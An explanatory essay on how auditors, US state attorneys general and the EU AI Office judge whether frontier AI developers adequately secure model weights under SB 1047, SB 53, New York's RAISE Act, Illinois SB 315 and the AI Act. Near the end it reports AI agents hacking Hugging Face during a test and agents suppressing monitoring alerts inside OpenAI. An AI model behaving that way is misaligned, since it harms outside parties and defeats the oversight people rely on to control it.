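# Who decides whether a frontier AI developer's security is good enough: auditors, attorneys general and the EU AI Office

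## What do the laws require of a developer's security, and which words need interpreting?

Frontier AI developers are companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have passed laws that touch on how these companies protect their models from theft. Some legal texts call for "reasonable" or "adequate" protection, while others require the company to publish its security practices and follow them. None specifies how capable a thief the protection must stop, so someone else must decide for each developer whether its security is good enough. Legislators have given or tried to give parts of that job to outside auditors, state attorneys general (the chief legal officers of US states, who can take companies to court) and the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises providers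 of general-purpose AI models.

### What a thief gets

A trained model consists largely of its weights, a very long list of numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Training adjusts those numbers, so the weights hold the results of the developer's spending on data, computing power and research, and anyone who copies them has the model. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by RAND, a nonprofit research organisation in the United States, cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It estimated that someone who already had such weights could run the model for less than half a cent per 750 words or so. Newer models have long overtaken these two, but weights are still worth stealing because running a stolen model costs so much less than making one.

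A developer also cannot control a stolen copy of its model or get it back. A company that offers its model over the internet can watch for misuse, refuse requests, close accounts or withdraw the model, but it can do none of this to a copy on somebody else's computers. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. If a model can give real help with a biological weapon or a large cyberattack, its theft endangers people who have no connection with the company.

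Suppose a developer keeps its weights only on central servers, makes staff log in with hardware keys, and hires an outside firm to test its defences once a year. These measures would probably stop a criminal who sends the same fake login page to ten thousand companies, but probably not an intelligence service that pays one of the engineers or knows of a software flaw nobody else has found. If a security duty doesn't specify which attackers the developer must protect against, whoever applies the duty has to decide whether the measures are good enough.

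### The wording of the five texts

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) came closest to specifying which attackers a developer must defend against. The legislature passed it in August 2024, but the governor vetoed it. The bill would have required a developer, before training began, to implement "reasonable administrative, technical, and physical cybersecurity protections" against unauthorised access, misuse and unsafe modification of the model. These protections would have had to be "appropriate in light of the risks associated with the covered model", including risks from "advanced persistent threats or other sophisticated actors".

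Security professionals use "advanced persistent threat" to mean an intruder with the skill and money to get into a network and stay there. The bill defined it as an adversary with "sophisticated levels of expertise and significant resources" who can work by cyber means, by physical means and by deception, but set no specific level of capability. A rich ransomware gang arguably fits the definition, and so does the foreign intelligence service of a large state, though defences that hold against the gang may well fail against the service. On the most natural reading, the developer had only to take the risk from sophisticated actors into account when choosing its protections, and the protections did not have to defeat them. Outside guidance would not have settled how strong the protections had to be, because the bill told developers only to "consider" industry best practices and the publications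 of bodies such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology.

The California Legislature's next attempt, *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), became law. Its main duties apply to "large" frontier developers, those that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and whose group had revenues above $500 million in the previous year. Such a company must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a frontier AI framework explaining how it manages catastrophic risk. The framework must describe how the company "approaches" ten subjects. The seventh is the cybersecurity meant to stop "internal or external parties" from altering or moving "unreleased model weights" without permission. The statute does not define "unreleased", which presumably means weights that the developer has not published for anyone to download.

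SB 53's security clause describes attackers only as "internal or external", which covers everyone from an employee to a hostile state without ranking them. The clause also drops the word "reasonable". That word remains in the rule on false statements, which spares a developer whose statement was made in good faith and was "reasonable under the circumstances", but the test there applies to what the company told the public about its risks and its framework. The legislature wrote in its findings that safety depends partly on developers "taking due care" in proportion to the risks they can foresee. However, this passage is a declaration of intent, and the penalty clause contains no penalty for carelessness as such.

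New York and Illinois copied the Californian clause. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three states as sharing one core template, and their wording on weights is identical. The wording around it differs. New York passed its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in 2025, then replaced the text in 2026 to bring it closer to California's. The amending bill, S8828 (New York State Senate, 2026), requires the developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each subject, so someone will have to decide how much detail is enough. California's law requires only a description of how the developer "approaches" each subject. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, usually known as SB 315, also uses "approaches".

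The EU AI Act's security requirement is structured differently and applies to providers of models with systemic risk, the act's category for the most capable general-purpose models. Article 55(1)(d), which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reprints in *Article 55*, obliges them to "ensure an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. An explanatory paragraph in the act's preamble, which the European Commission publishes as *Recital 115*, says this protection should take into account accidental leaks, unauthorised releases, the circumvention of safety measures, cyberattacks and theft, but does not specify who might cause them. It ends with a call for measures "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks involved", which is close to the language of SB 1047, except that SB 1047 also mentions sophisticated actors.

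The word "adequate" appears again in the second paragraph of *Article 55*. Providers may rely on a code of practice to show that they comply, but a provider that follows neither an approved code nor a European harmonised standard must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance for assessment by the Commission". ASIS International reports that the Code of Practice of July 2025 also repeats the phrase about an adequate level of cybersecurity before setting out particular measures.

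### Being secure, and keeping to one's own framework

These texts contain two kinds of duty. One is to be secure to some standard, which Article 55(1)(d) requires and SB 1047's clause on reasonable protections would have required. The other is to publish one's practices and follow them, which SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 require for weight security. SB 1047 contained both, since it also required developers to write a safety and security protocol and carry it out "as written".

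The two duties require different work from whoever applies them. Suppose a framework contains the sentence: "Forty named employees can reach the weights, and our security team reviews the list every quarter." Checking compliance means obtaining the list, counting the names, and asking for the records of the last four reviews. A careful auditor can do this without knowing much about espionage. Judging adequacy means deciding whether an attacker who wants the weights would get them anyway, through one of the forty employees, a forgotten backup, or a flaw in the system that verifies those employees' identities. That requires a view about who the attacker is and what the attacker can do, in addition to the framework and the review records.

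Complying with a framework is different from having good security. A developer with forty-three names on the list and one missed review has broken its framework, even if its defences are the best in the industry. A developer that promises little and does what it promised has complied, even if it would be easy to steal from. SB 53's penalty clause covers a company that fails to comply with "its own frontier AI framework". SB 315 also requires an outside compliance audit, in which the auditor must report whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the section of the act that contains the framework duty.

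The duty to publish and follow a framework does, however, place some demands on its content. All three state laws penalise a developer that fails to publish a "compliant" document, and an enforcer could argue that a framework that omits insiders isn't compliant, because the statutes expressly mention internal parties. It would be harder to argue this about a framework that discusses insiders only weakly, though New York's "in detail" wording gives its enforcers a slightly stronger argument.

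The developer's own wording can also bring back the question of whether its security is adequate. If its framework promises that its security will stop state-backed hackers, anyone checking that promise must judge whether the security can stop them. The promise specifies the kind of attacker, a detail the statute left out. If the framework promises "appropriate" security instead, it raises the same problem of defining adequacy that the statute's writers faced. A company that thinks about enforcement has some reason to prefer narrow promises that are easy to check, such as the forty names.

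The three state laws do use the word "adequacy". The fourth subject of the framework is how the developer reviews the "adequacy of mitigations" when it decides whether to deploy a model or use it extensively inside the company. Under these laws, then, the developer itself judges whether the protections suffice.

### A scale for attackers

RAND's report offers a way to measure how much room "reasonable" and "adequate" leave for interpretation. After interviewing 32 experts, including national security officials and security staff at frontier AI companies, the researchers sorted attacking operations into five classes by skill and resources and defined a security level for each. A system at a given level can "likely" thwart operations in the corresponding class, and each level includes the protections of the levels below it.

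| Security level | Attacker that it should stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs: hobbyist hackers, and experienced ones who attack at random |
| SL2 | Professionals who look for easy targets and put moderate effort into any one of them |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates, industrial spies, well-resourced terrorist groups and insiders such as disgruntled employees |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies |
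| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states |

"Reasonable" can be read in ways that lead to different security levels. One enforcer might ask what sensible companies ordinarily do, which leads to something near SL2, described by RAND as mainly the fundamentals and the latest industry best practices, applied without gaps. Another might ask what a stolen model could do and who would go to the trouble of stealing it. That enforcer would soon have to consider foreign intelligence services, which leads to SL4. Both are recognisable ways of deciding what reasonable care demands. "Adequate" is also ambiguous, since any level of protection is adequate against some attackers.

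The two answers require very different security. At SL2, the developer keeps the weights on servers, never on laptops, staff confirm sensitive actions with hardware keys, and outsiders review the security. Most of this is familiar to any well-run technology company. At SL4, the developer isolates the storage that holds the weights, uses hardware to limit how fast data can leave it, and bans electronic devices from the area around it. RAND listed 38 ways to steal weights. It judged eight of them likely infeasible for attackers up to the third class but feasible for one or both of the classes above. A developer could therefore fully meet SL3 and still have no defense against those eight.

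RAND's scale also helps interpret the texts that say a little about the attacker. RAND treats state actors as the typical advanced persistent threat, which would put SB 1047's clause on such threats at SL4 or SL5. But the bill's definition arguably includes criminal syndicates too, in which case SL3 might be enough. The state laws that followed refer to "internal" parties. RAND includes insiders at SL3 but not at SL2, so a framework that deals seriously with theft by employees goes beyond SL2. The three statutes require a developer to describe its practices and follow that description, but they don't require it to reach SL3.

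RAND did not design the levels as a legal test. The report calls its benchmarks neither "a complete standard nor a compliance regime", and it concedes that experts argue over whether a given real system meets a given level. The interviewees agreed much less about what the two strongest classes of attacker can do than about weaker ones, which makes adequacy harder to judge where the stakes are highest. The scale also doesn't specify which level to require. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach from weights to a developer's research know-how and calls its version "conditional rather than prescriptive". It describes the protection that is likely necessary against a given attacker, but someone still has to specify that attacker.

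### Who applies each text

As of October 2026, only the Californian and European duties are in force. Summaries of the Illinois act, such as *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), say it takes effect on 1 January 2027, but its framework duty and yearly audit start a year later. In the three states, the attorney general brings the case and a court decides it.

| Text | Outside auditor | Agency | Attorney general | In force |
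|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (California) | Yearly audit planned | Government Operations Agency, for rules on audits | Could have sued | Never (vetoed) |
| SB 53 (California) | None required | Office of Emergency Services, for incident reports and risk summaries | Alone can sue for penalties | 1 January 2026 |
| RAISE Act as amended (New York) | None required | New office in the Department of Financial Services, which can make rules | Can sue for penalties | From 1 January 2027 |
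| SB 315 (Illinois) | Yearly compliance audit | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, for incident reports and risk summaries | Alone can sue for penalties under the framework and audit duties | From 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 1 January 2028 |
| Article 55(1)(d), AI Act (EU) | None required | European Commission, through its AI Office | No role | 2 August 2025 |

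## Who would have judged security under SB 1047?

Under SB 1047, five parties would have had a role in judging a developer's security. The developer would have written down the protections it considered sufficient, and an outside auditor would have checked them every year. A state agency would have made rules for the auditors and guidance for the developers. The Attorney General could have sued, and a court would have made the final decision. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, so this arrangement never took effect. Of the four American texts, SB 1047 specified most fully who should decide whether a developer's protections were reasonable.

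### The developer's protocol

Under SB 1047, a developer would have had to write a safety and security protocol setting out its protections and procedures before training a model. The protocol would have had to state its requirements "in an objective manner" and in enough detail for a third party to "readily ascertain" whether the developer had followed them. It would also have had to specify protections that, once carried out, would satisfy the developer's legal duty to take reasonable care, meaning the care a sensible developer would have taken.

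Because of the second demand, a developer could have followed its protocol perfectly and still broken the law if the protocol was too weak. SB 53 has no comparable rule.

The developer would also have had to assess its own protocol once a year. Its chief technology officer, or someone more senior, would have signed an annual statement of compliance for the Attorney General, including an assessment of the risk that following the protocol "may be insufficient" to prevent critical harms. The bill defined these as mass casualties, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that cause at least $500 million of damage, and disasters of similar size. Because the Attorney General could also sue the developer, the developer would have had a strong reason to keep the statement bland.

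### The auditor

From 1 January 2026, each developer would have had to hire an outside auditor every year. The developer could redact parts of the published protocol to protect public safety, trade secrets or confidential information, and descriptions of its defences would presumably have been among the first parts redacted. The auditor would have had access to the unredacted material "as necessary". The bill required the auditor's report to assess in detail the developer's steps to comply and its internal controls, including whether it had given senior staff real power to enforce the protocol. The report also had to list any instances of noncompliance, recommend improvements and be signed by the lead auditor.

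The bill called for an audit of compliance with all of section 22603, including the duty to have reasonable cybersecurity protections. Read literally, it would have required the auditor to decide whether the protections were good enough for the risks, as well as whether the developer had done what it promised. Anthropic (2024) read the clause in much the same way in a letter to Newsom that August, pointing out that auditors would have to measure compliance with every requirement in the bill, including the language about "reasonable care".

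The list of what the report must contain suits a narrower job. An auditor can describe a developer's "steps to comply" by recording that the developer hired a firm to attack its network and fixed what the firm found, without giving an opinion on whether a foreign intelligence service would get in. Auditors would have had some reason to stop there, because the developer chose them and the bill's final text did not require accreditation. The literal reading seems legally stronger, but auditors' practice would probably have depended on the rules the state wrote for them.

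A critical report would have had no automatic consequence. The developer would have had to publish a redacted copy and send it to the Attorney General, but not to adopt the recommendations. The final bill did not require a clean report before a developer could release a model.

### The agency and its board

The Government Operations Agency, which houses the state's Department of Technology, would have had to issue binding audit rules by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, to ensure the audits' "integrity, independence, efficiency, and effectiveness". On the same schedule, it would have issued guidance for developers on preventing unreasonable risks, including "more specific components of, or requirements under" their duties. Nothing in the bill would have stopped the agency from naming an attacker in this guidance, for example by advising developers to withstand the state-sponsored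 groups at SL4 on RAND's scale.

The agency could issue binding rules for auditors but only guidance for developers, who had to consider it and could then depart from it. The boundary between the two powers was unclear. If a binding rule had required auditors to report whether a developer's model weights were secure against an attack by a state-backed group, developers would have been under pressure to meet that standard even though no rule required them to. Anthropic found the interplay between agency and auditors ambiguous for this sort of reason. It thought the arrangement could produce well-defined standards and a working audit profession or, if the state handled it badly, audits that missed "the core safety aspects of the bill".

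Neither the rules nor the guidance could take effect until a Board of Frontier Models had approved them. The board would have had nine members:

| Seats | Member | Appointed by |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Open-source community | Governor |
| 1 | AI industry | Governor |
| 1 | Expert in chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | Governor |
| 1 | Expert in AI safety | Governor |
| 1 | Expert in cybersecurity of critical infrastructure | Governor |
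| 2 | Academics with expertise in AI | Speaker of the Assembly |
| 2 | No background specified | Senate Rules Committee |

Only one seat therefore called for security expertise, and that was in protecting infrastructure such as power stations and water systems. Specialists in this field know a good deal about state-backed intruders, but much of their work is preventing disruption, whereas a developer has to prevent its model's weights from being copied. Board members also could not have held a financial interest in any company the board regulated. The rule was sensible, but it would have excluded anyone who had secured a frontier model's weights and still held shares in their employer.

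Audits would have begun a year before the state had to write any rules for them. Auditors in 2026 would have had only the bill's instruction to follow "best practices for auditors", and nobody had yet audited a developer under such a law. If the agency had missed its deadline, the gap would have lasted longer. The bill provided for such a delay with the computing thresholds, which would have stayed in force until the agency set new ones, but it had no similar fallback for audits.

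Section 22603(e)(2), which binds auditors to the state's rules, also appears to contain a drafting error. It refers to rules made under subdivision (d) of the relevant section of the Government Code, but that subdivision covers computing thresholds, and the audit rules are in subdivision (e). The error probably dates from a renumbering and would probably have had little effect, because subdivision (e) itself makes the audit requirements binding.

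### The Attorney General and the court

The Attorney General would have received the redacted protocol and audit report automatically, and the full versions on request. The developer would also have had to report safety incidents, including any theft of weights, within 72 hours, and would have been barred from stopping employees from disclosing violations. The Attorney General would thus have had most of what the auditor had put in writing, but the bill did not provide for the Attorney General's staff to examine the developer's systems.

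If the Attorney General sued, the court would have had to decide whether the developer had exercised reasonable care. Section 22606(b) listed four considerations that were "relevant but not conclusive":

1. the quality of the developer's protocol;
2. how faithfully the developer implemented and followed it;
3. whether the protocol, both as written and as carried out, was "inferior, comparable, or superior" to what other companies with similarly powerful models had;
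4. how well and how rigorously the developer looked into the risks of critical harm, recorded them, assessed them and dealt with them.

The comparison with other developers would have given a court something concrete to work with, but if that comparison settled the matter, the industry could set its own standard by being uniformly weak. Suppose five companies train models of similar power and all protect their weights at about SL2, which stops professionals looking for easy targets. An intelligence service then steals the weights of one. The victim's lawyers would point out that its protocol was "comparable" to those of the other four.

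Under the bill's wording, a court could not have settled the matter just by comparing developers. It could have found all five protocols poor, because their quality does not depend on what rivals do. Nor does the rigour of a company's work on risk. A developer that identified foreign intelligence services as likely thieves in its own assessment, then prepared only for criminals, would look careless whatever its rivals did. But the bill supplied no other measure of a protocol's quality, so the judge would have had to rely on expert witnesses, the audit report and whatever guidance the agency had issued by then.

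Comparing developers with one another works better when at least one has strong security. If one of the five reaches SL4, the other four look inferior and each has a reason to catch up. Even then, the bill did not specify whether a court should compare the defendant with the best of its peers or with the typical one. There might also be few peers. A company that trains a model well ahead of all others has no comparable developer, and its model may also be the one most worth stealing. Developers would also have redacted the sensitive parts of their published protocols. The Attorney General could demand every developer's full protocol, but using one company's defences as evidence against another would presumably have led to a dispute over who could read them.

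The bill's text also leaves some doubt about whether the four considerations applied to the security of model weights. They concerned "reasonable care", whereas the security clause required "reasonable" protections and did not mention care. A court would probably have used them anyway. The protocol had to describe in detail how the developer would fulfil all its obligations, so its quality was relevant to security too.

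### Penalties

A court could have imposed a civil penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, at market prices, for a first violation and up to 30 percent for any later one. The bill covered newly trained models whose computing power cost more than $100 million, so the limits for a model just over that threshold would have been about $10 million and $30 million. These penalties would have applied only if the violation caused death, bodily harm, harm to property, or theft or misappropriation of property, or posed an imminent risk or threat to public safety.

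A developer with poor defences and no break-in would thus normally have escaped a fine. If its model weights had been stolen, however, the Attorney General could have argued that the violation had caused "theft" of "property", because the clause does not say that the property must belong to someone other than the developer. On that reading, the state could have fined a company for letting its own model be stolen, without waiting to see what the thief did with it. A stolen model mostly endangers people outside the company, which is a reason to fine the developer even though it is the victim of a crime.

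Before any harm, the Attorney General could still have asked for an injunction, a court order to change or stop some conduct. *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, which Calvin wrote for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, a sponsor of the bill, explains that Californian law allows injunctions only against wrongful acts that threaten irreparable injury, a bar it calls "high but reachable". Anthropic called the power to enforce the entire bill before anything had gone wrong "a vector for overreach". The case for this power is perhaps strongest for weight security, since nobody can retrieve stolen weights. But weight security would also have been the hardest for a court to judge, because the court would have had no successful attack as evidence that the protections were unreasonable.

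The bill set separate, smaller penalties for auditors: up to $50,000 for a first violation, $100,000 for a later one and $10 million in total for related violations. They would have applied to auditors who broke the rules on purpose or recklessly, or who knowingly misrepresented something in a report. An auditor who examined the defences honestly but overlooked a serious weakness would not have been fined under this clause.

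The clause appears to contain two more drafting mistakes. It singles out paragraph (6) of the audit provision, which requires the developer to publish the report, but the ban on knowing misrepresentation by auditors is in paragraph (7). This would have mattered little in practice, since the clause also covers intentional violations of the other paragraphs, and a knowing misrepresentation is intentional. The clause also ties the $50,000 and $100,000 limits to violations of section 22604, which governs operators of large computing clusters. An auditor facing a fine could at least have argued that those limits did not apply to auditors.

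### How the power to set the standard shrank

Legislators amended the bill ten times between March and August 2024, according to LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB1047 Compare Versions* (2024). Earlier versions gave much more of the work to a new state body, the Frontier Model Division. The March version appears in the Senate Judiciary Committee's staff analysis, *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), and a version with June committee amendments appears in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024).

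| | March 2024 | June 2024, with committee amendments | Final text, August 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| State body | Frontier Model Division, in the Department of Technology | Frontier Model Division, in the Government Operations Agency, under a five-member board | Government Operations Agency, with a nine-member board |
| What developers do with state guidance | Implement it | Consider it | Consider it |
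| Auditors | State sets up accreditation; audits "as appropriate" | Accredited auditor must certify compliance before release, from 2028 | Yearly audit from 2026, no accreditation |
| Fine without harm or imminent threat | Possible | Possible | Not possible for breaches of the security duty |

Under the March version, developers that could not rule out dangerous capabilities in advance would have had to implement the Division's guidance, along with guidance from federal and industry sources. If the Division had written that weights must withstand a state-backed operation, those developers would have had to comply. In early June, the bill still required developers to implement the Division's guidance. The Assembly's privacy committee then proposed that developers only have to consider it.

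The same committee amendments gave auditors more power. A developer would have needed a certificate from an accredited auditor before using or releasing a model, so an auditor who thought the security inadequate could have kept a product off the market. The committee's staff recognised how much power this gave to whoever accredited the auditors, and wrote that the Division would determine "how strictly to enforce compliance". The amendments added the five-member board to supervise the Division.

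The August amendments removed the Division from the bill and gave its powers to set computing thresholds, issue safety guidance and regulate auditors to the existing Government Operations Agency. Calvin attributed the change to people who worried about "excessive institutional overhead". The board grew to nine members, with new seats for experts in weapons, infrastructure security and AI safety. The Division would also have advised the Attorney General on possible violations, but the final text did not reassign that task. The Attorney General would have had to rely on in-house lawyers, hired experts and the auditor's report to judge a developer's security.

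The wording of the final bill dates from the same months. According to Calvin, the August amendments replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care" throughout, because nobody could foresee every way a model might do harm. The security clause gained the word "reasonable" sometime after the June analysis, which reproduced the clause without it. Before the bill listed four considerations for courts, the Division was to draft model jury instructions on a similar list of questions, including how a developer's protocol compared with those of its peers.

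### The argument over vague standards

CalChamber (2024), California's chamber of commerce, called SB 1047's requirements "confusing and infeasible" in April. In June, on behalf of a coalition of trade associations, it told the Assembly committee that developers would face harsh penalties for breaking "vague and impractical" rules. Both complaints were about the whole bill, and companies probably objected more to its testing requirements than to its security clause.

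Anthropic (2024) objected more specifically in a July letter to the Assembly's appropriations committee. It argued that the Division and the other enforcers had no first-hand experience of building frontier models and would have a "broad yet vague" mandate in a field with no established best practices. As evidence, it cited its own safety policy, which company leaders had spent months drafting and which still turned out to have many ambiguities when applied to a first product launch. Anthropic therefore wanted the state to require a protocol, police the developer's honesty about it, and otherwise step in mainly after a catastrophe, when a court could consider whether a poor protocol had contributed.

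Anthropic had an obvious interest in less supervision, but that doesn't weaken its point about expertise. Liability after a catastrophe suits some risks better than others. It gives a developer a reason to protect its weights, but it doesn't give anyone outside the company a way to notice bad protection in time to fix it. Anthropic told Newsom in August that transparency alone could let companies "declare very weak safety and security practices" and face little more than public disapproval. By then it judged that the benefits of the amended bill "likely outweigh its costs", though it was not certain.

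Supporters saw the open wording as a strength. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, a supporters' guide to the August text, noted that the bill let developers choose how to attain adequate cybersecurity. It also described reasonable care as an extremely common standard that already applied to developers under ordinary liability law. That is a fair answer to the objection that the standard was new, but a weaker one to the charge of vagueness, because someone still has to decide which thieves a sensible developer prepares for.

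### The veto

The Assembly passed the bill by 49 votes to 15 and the Senate by 29 to 9, according to *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly* and *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*, both from Senator Scott Wiener's office. Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, objected mainly to the bill selecting models by the cost and computing power of their training. He argued that smaller, specialised models might prove as dangerous, so a law about the largest ones could give the public "a false sense of security". He also complained that the bill ignored whether a system worked in a high-risk setting or with sensitive data, and that it was not based on an empirical analysis of where AI systems were heading. These objections had little to do with who would judge security. He agreed that developers should have to adopt safety protocols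 and that a law for California alone might be justified.

In his veto message, Newsom mentioned the Board of Frontier Models once, when he described the bill, and did not discuss the auditors or the reasonable-care standard. After the veto he convened a working group on frontier models (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 53 (Wiener)*, 2025). The following year the legislature passed SB 53, which omitted SB 1047's yearly audit, board and duty to have reasonable protections.

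## What do state attorneys general judge under today's frontier AI laws, and what can they find out?

SB 53 and its counterparts in New York and Illinois leave most enforcement to state attorneys general. These officials judge whether a large developer published a frontier AI framework, kept to it, described it honestly and reported serious incidents. None of the three laws plainly makes weak security a violation. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November 2026 for developing models without adequate safeguards, but he relied on older, more general laws.

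### What counts as a violation

In SB 53, the California Legislature set a civil penalty for a large developer that does any of the following:

- fails to publish or submit a compliant version of a document that the act requires;
- makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, its management of that risk, or its compliance with its framework;
- fails to report a critical safety incident;
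- fails to comply with its own framework.

"Catastrophic risk" means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

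Only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty, which depends on the severity of the violation and cannot exceed $1 million per violation. The act does not specify whether a breach lasting ninety days counts as one violation or ninety, which could matter more than the limit itself. For a company at the $500 million revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2 percent of annual revenue. SB 1047's lowest limit would have been about ten times as high. New York's law allows up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. In Illinois, only the attorney general will be able to seek penalties over frameworks, starting in 2028.

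SB 53's penalty clause also covers only large frontier developers, although every frontier developer must report critical safety incidents and tell the truth about catastrophic risk. A start-up that trained a sufficiently large model and hid an incident would break the act without owing this penalty.

The good-faith defence covers only statements. Suppose a company announces that everyone with access to its model weights logs in with a hardware key, as its framework requires, and later finds an old contractor account without one. The announcement does not violate the act if the company believed it and had reasonable grounds to. But the company has still failed to follow its framework, and good faith is no defence to that. At most, its honesty might reduce the penalty by making the violation look less severe.

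A developer can also change the promises in its framework. If the change is material, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. An attorney general who alleges a breach must therefore first establish which version applied at the time. The act sets no test for whether the justification is a good one.

In February 2026, within six weeks of SB 53 taking effect, a watchdog group called the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI's published framework requires models with high cybersecurity risk to have special safeguards against deception and the sabotage of safety research. The group argued that the model had reached that level and that OpenAI did not appear to have put the safeguards in place before release. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, but it conceded that the wording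 was "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify its intent in the safety report published with the model.

The same problem could arise in a case about the theft of weights, which this dispute did not involve. An attorney general would have to prove what the company promised before proving that it broke the promise. If a court accepted the critics' reading, the company's sincere belief in its own reading would not excuse the breach. A search of public reports on 4 December 2026 found no suit for an SB 53 penalty, over this complaint or any other.

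### A framework that was followed but too weak

Suppose a developer openly describes protections at about SL2 on RAND's scale, enough to stop professional attackers looking for easy targets, and implements all of them. A foreign intelligence service then copies the model's weights. It is unclear whether the Attorney General could sue the developer under SB 53, because the developer described its protections truthfully and did what it said it would.

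Weak protection does not appear to be a violation in itself, because the penalty clause lists particular failures and weak protection is not among them. The framework only has to describe how the developer "approaches" cybersecurity, and a developer can describe a poor approach accurately. The act's history also favours the developer, because a court could easily conclude that the legislature deliberately dropped SB 1047's duty to have reasonable protections.

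The Attorney General's best reply relies on the act's definition of a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks". The definition of catastrophic risk covers a developer's "storage" of a model as well as its use. If a document's protocols could not keep a dangerous model from a likely thief, the Attorney General could argue that they do not mitigate the risk, so the document is not a framework under the act and the developer has failed to publish a compliant one. The act also requires courts to interpret it liberally to carry out its purposes.

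This argument probably reads too much into the definition. It would turn a duty to publish into a duty to be secure, and it would be odd for a legislature to hide such a large duty in a definition. The act's clearest purpose is transparency, which a frank account of weak security serves well. The argument seems likely to succeed only against a document too thin to contain a real protocol.

The developer's own risk assessments may give the Attorney General a stronger case. The framework must cover how the developer applies protections "based on the results" of its assessments of dangerous capabilities. If the developer promises to match security to risk, and an internal assessment concludes that a new model will attract state-backed thieves, leaving that model at SL2 would break the framework. A court would first have to decide, though, whether the protections matched the risk.

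The Attorney General can also try to prove a company's public statements false, such as a claim that its weights are safe from the most sophisticated attackers. The good-faith defence would apply only if the company believed the claim and had reasonable grounds for it. A memo in which its security team expressed doubts would weaken the defence on both points.

Neither route works against the example's frank developer, which promised and claimed little. SB 53 probably provides no penalty in that case. But the act's duties are cumulative with those under other laws, and it does not limit existing remedies, so the Attorney General could still sue under another law.

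### What reaches the attorney general

Under SB 53, developers send most of their reports to the Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster agency.

| Information | Who receives it first | How the Attorney General gets it |
|---|---|---|
| Framework | The public, with redactions | Must demand the redacted parts |
| Critical safety incident report | Office of Emergency Services, within 15 days | The office may pass it on |
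| Summary of risks from internal use of models | Office of Emergency Services, every three months or on another reasonable schedule set by the developer | The act has no clause on passing it on |
| Report from an employee | Attorney General, if the employee chooses | Directly |
| Security records, test results, internal messages | Nobody | Subpoena or lawsuit |

If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, which may be a law enforcement agency, within 24 hours. The Office of Emergency Services must restrict the summaries of internal-use risk to staff with a specific need to know. California's public records law does not cover these summaries, the incident reports or the employee reports, so outsiders cannot use it to check what the state has received.

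Most thefts of weights would not be reportable, because unauthorised access to weights, or their removal, is a critical safety incident only if it "results in death or bodily injury". If an intelligence service copies a model and studies it, the developer need not report the theft under this provision. Even if the thief later uses the copy to hurt people, the developer may never learn that the harm is connected to the theft. SB 1047's reporting duty would have covered any theft.

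The provisions that protect employees define incidents more widely, including thefts that cause only property damage or loss. They cover staff responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of such incidents, which should include the people who guard the weights. These employees may go to the Attorney General if they have reasonable cause to believe that the developer has broken the act or, even if it has broken no promise, that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk.

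A security engineer at the frank developer could therefore warn the Attorney General that its protections would not stop a likely thief, and the company could not lawfully punish her for it if the danger was serious enough. This seems to be the act's best channel for getting a judgment about adequacy to the Attorney General. The warning would not create a penalty that the act doesn't provide, but investigators could use it to decide which documents to demand.

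The reporting duty in California's SB 53 is narrow. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked the software platform Hugging Face during a test. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Politico report that the incident fell outside the act's disclosure and enforcement rules. OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked the state to strengthen it.

The definition also covers a model that deceives its developer to defeat monitoring, and a later discovery may come closer to meeting it. In early October, OpenAI reported that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). But the Attorney General would also have to show that the agents had used deception, outside a test designed to provoke it, and in a way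 that demonstrated a materially higher catastrophic risk.

In New York, reports will go to the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), a new office in the Department of Financial Services. From January 2027, developers will send it incident reports within 72 hours, or 24 hours in urgent cases, and quarterly summaries of risk from internal use, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*. In Illinois, reports will go to the Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security. In all three states, an agency outside the attorney general's office therefore receives the reports first.

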